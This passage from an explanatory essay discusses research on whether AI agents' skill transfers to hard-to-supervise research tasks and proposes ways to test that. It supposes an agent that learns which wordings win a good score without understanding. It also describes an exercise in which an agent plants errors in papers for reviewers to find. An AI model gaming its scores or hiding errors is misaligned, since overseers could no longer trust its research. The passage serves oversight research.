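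This counts against the idea that checkable tasks are enough, at least for small models with little training. Leading models train on a far wider range of tasks, and Amodei thinks that range is what matters. The comparison may also favour the reward model, because it and the AI judge both assess answers by what people tend to like. Skill at mathematics could transfer to research judgement better than to conversation, because mathematics and research both depend on careful reasoning. It could also transfer worse, because mathematics problems give no practice in choosing a question.

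Yin and colleagues could measure the transfer because a judge can score conversation reasonably well. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing, which supporters of the transfer argument sometimes cite as an example. People can tell good writing from bad, so developers can use human feedback to train models to write, and the models' skill needn't have come from mathematics or code. For a hard-to-supervise task, human feedback isn't reliable enough to train the model or to check whether it has improved.

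Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developer can't score such experiments, so the agent trains on predicting the results of existing honesty tests. One agent might learn to do this by understanding why models lie, and another by learning which wordings usually produce a good score. Both could predict 90% of the results correctly, but only the first would be likely to design a good new experiment. To tell the two apart, someone would have to score the experiments they design, which the developer still can't do.

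The same problem remains no matter how many related tasks the agent does well on. Each success makes transfer to the hard task more plausible, but how much more depends on how similar the two tasks are. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, though neither is ready yet. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict transfer without measuring it, or they could use methods such as debate to make the hard task easier to judge.

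### Tests on problems with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing all these methods on stand-ins for hard-to-supervise tasks. One kind is a question that only specialists can answer. Non-specialists try to supervise an agent, and the specialists' answers show whether they succeeded. The other kind is research that finished after the agent's training data ended.

An evaluator could use finished projects to directly test an agent's judgement in the middle of research. The evaluator would give the agent a project's meeting notes, intermediate documents and code up to a certain week, ask it to carry on, and compare its work with what the original team did. The record could stop just after a promising idea had failed, which is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong. However, the record contains results only for what the team tried, so if the agent suggests a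 different experiment, someone has to run it to find out whether it was better.

Researchers could use the same projects to study transfer. They would train copies of a model on different checkable tasks and see which training most improved its work on finished research. Older models are useful because more research has appeared since their training data ended. But they are also weaker, so training that works for them might not work for the latest models.

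Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can combine connected evidence by having them forecast sets of related events, such as election results in neighbouring districts. A single polling error can affect the forecasts for every district, so an agent that treats the districts as independent will be too confident about the overall result. The election results will show this within weeks.

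They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. A high score would mean that little had been lost in condensing the research, but not that the original conclusions were right, because a good condensed version of mistaken research would lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusions.

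Another proposal tests the reviewers: one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers know where the errors are, so they can measure which kinds reviewers miss and which ways of reviewing catch the most. A low detection rate would be a clear warning, but a high one would be only indirect evidence about ordinary AI-written research, because the errors an agent hides on request may differ from those it makes by accident.
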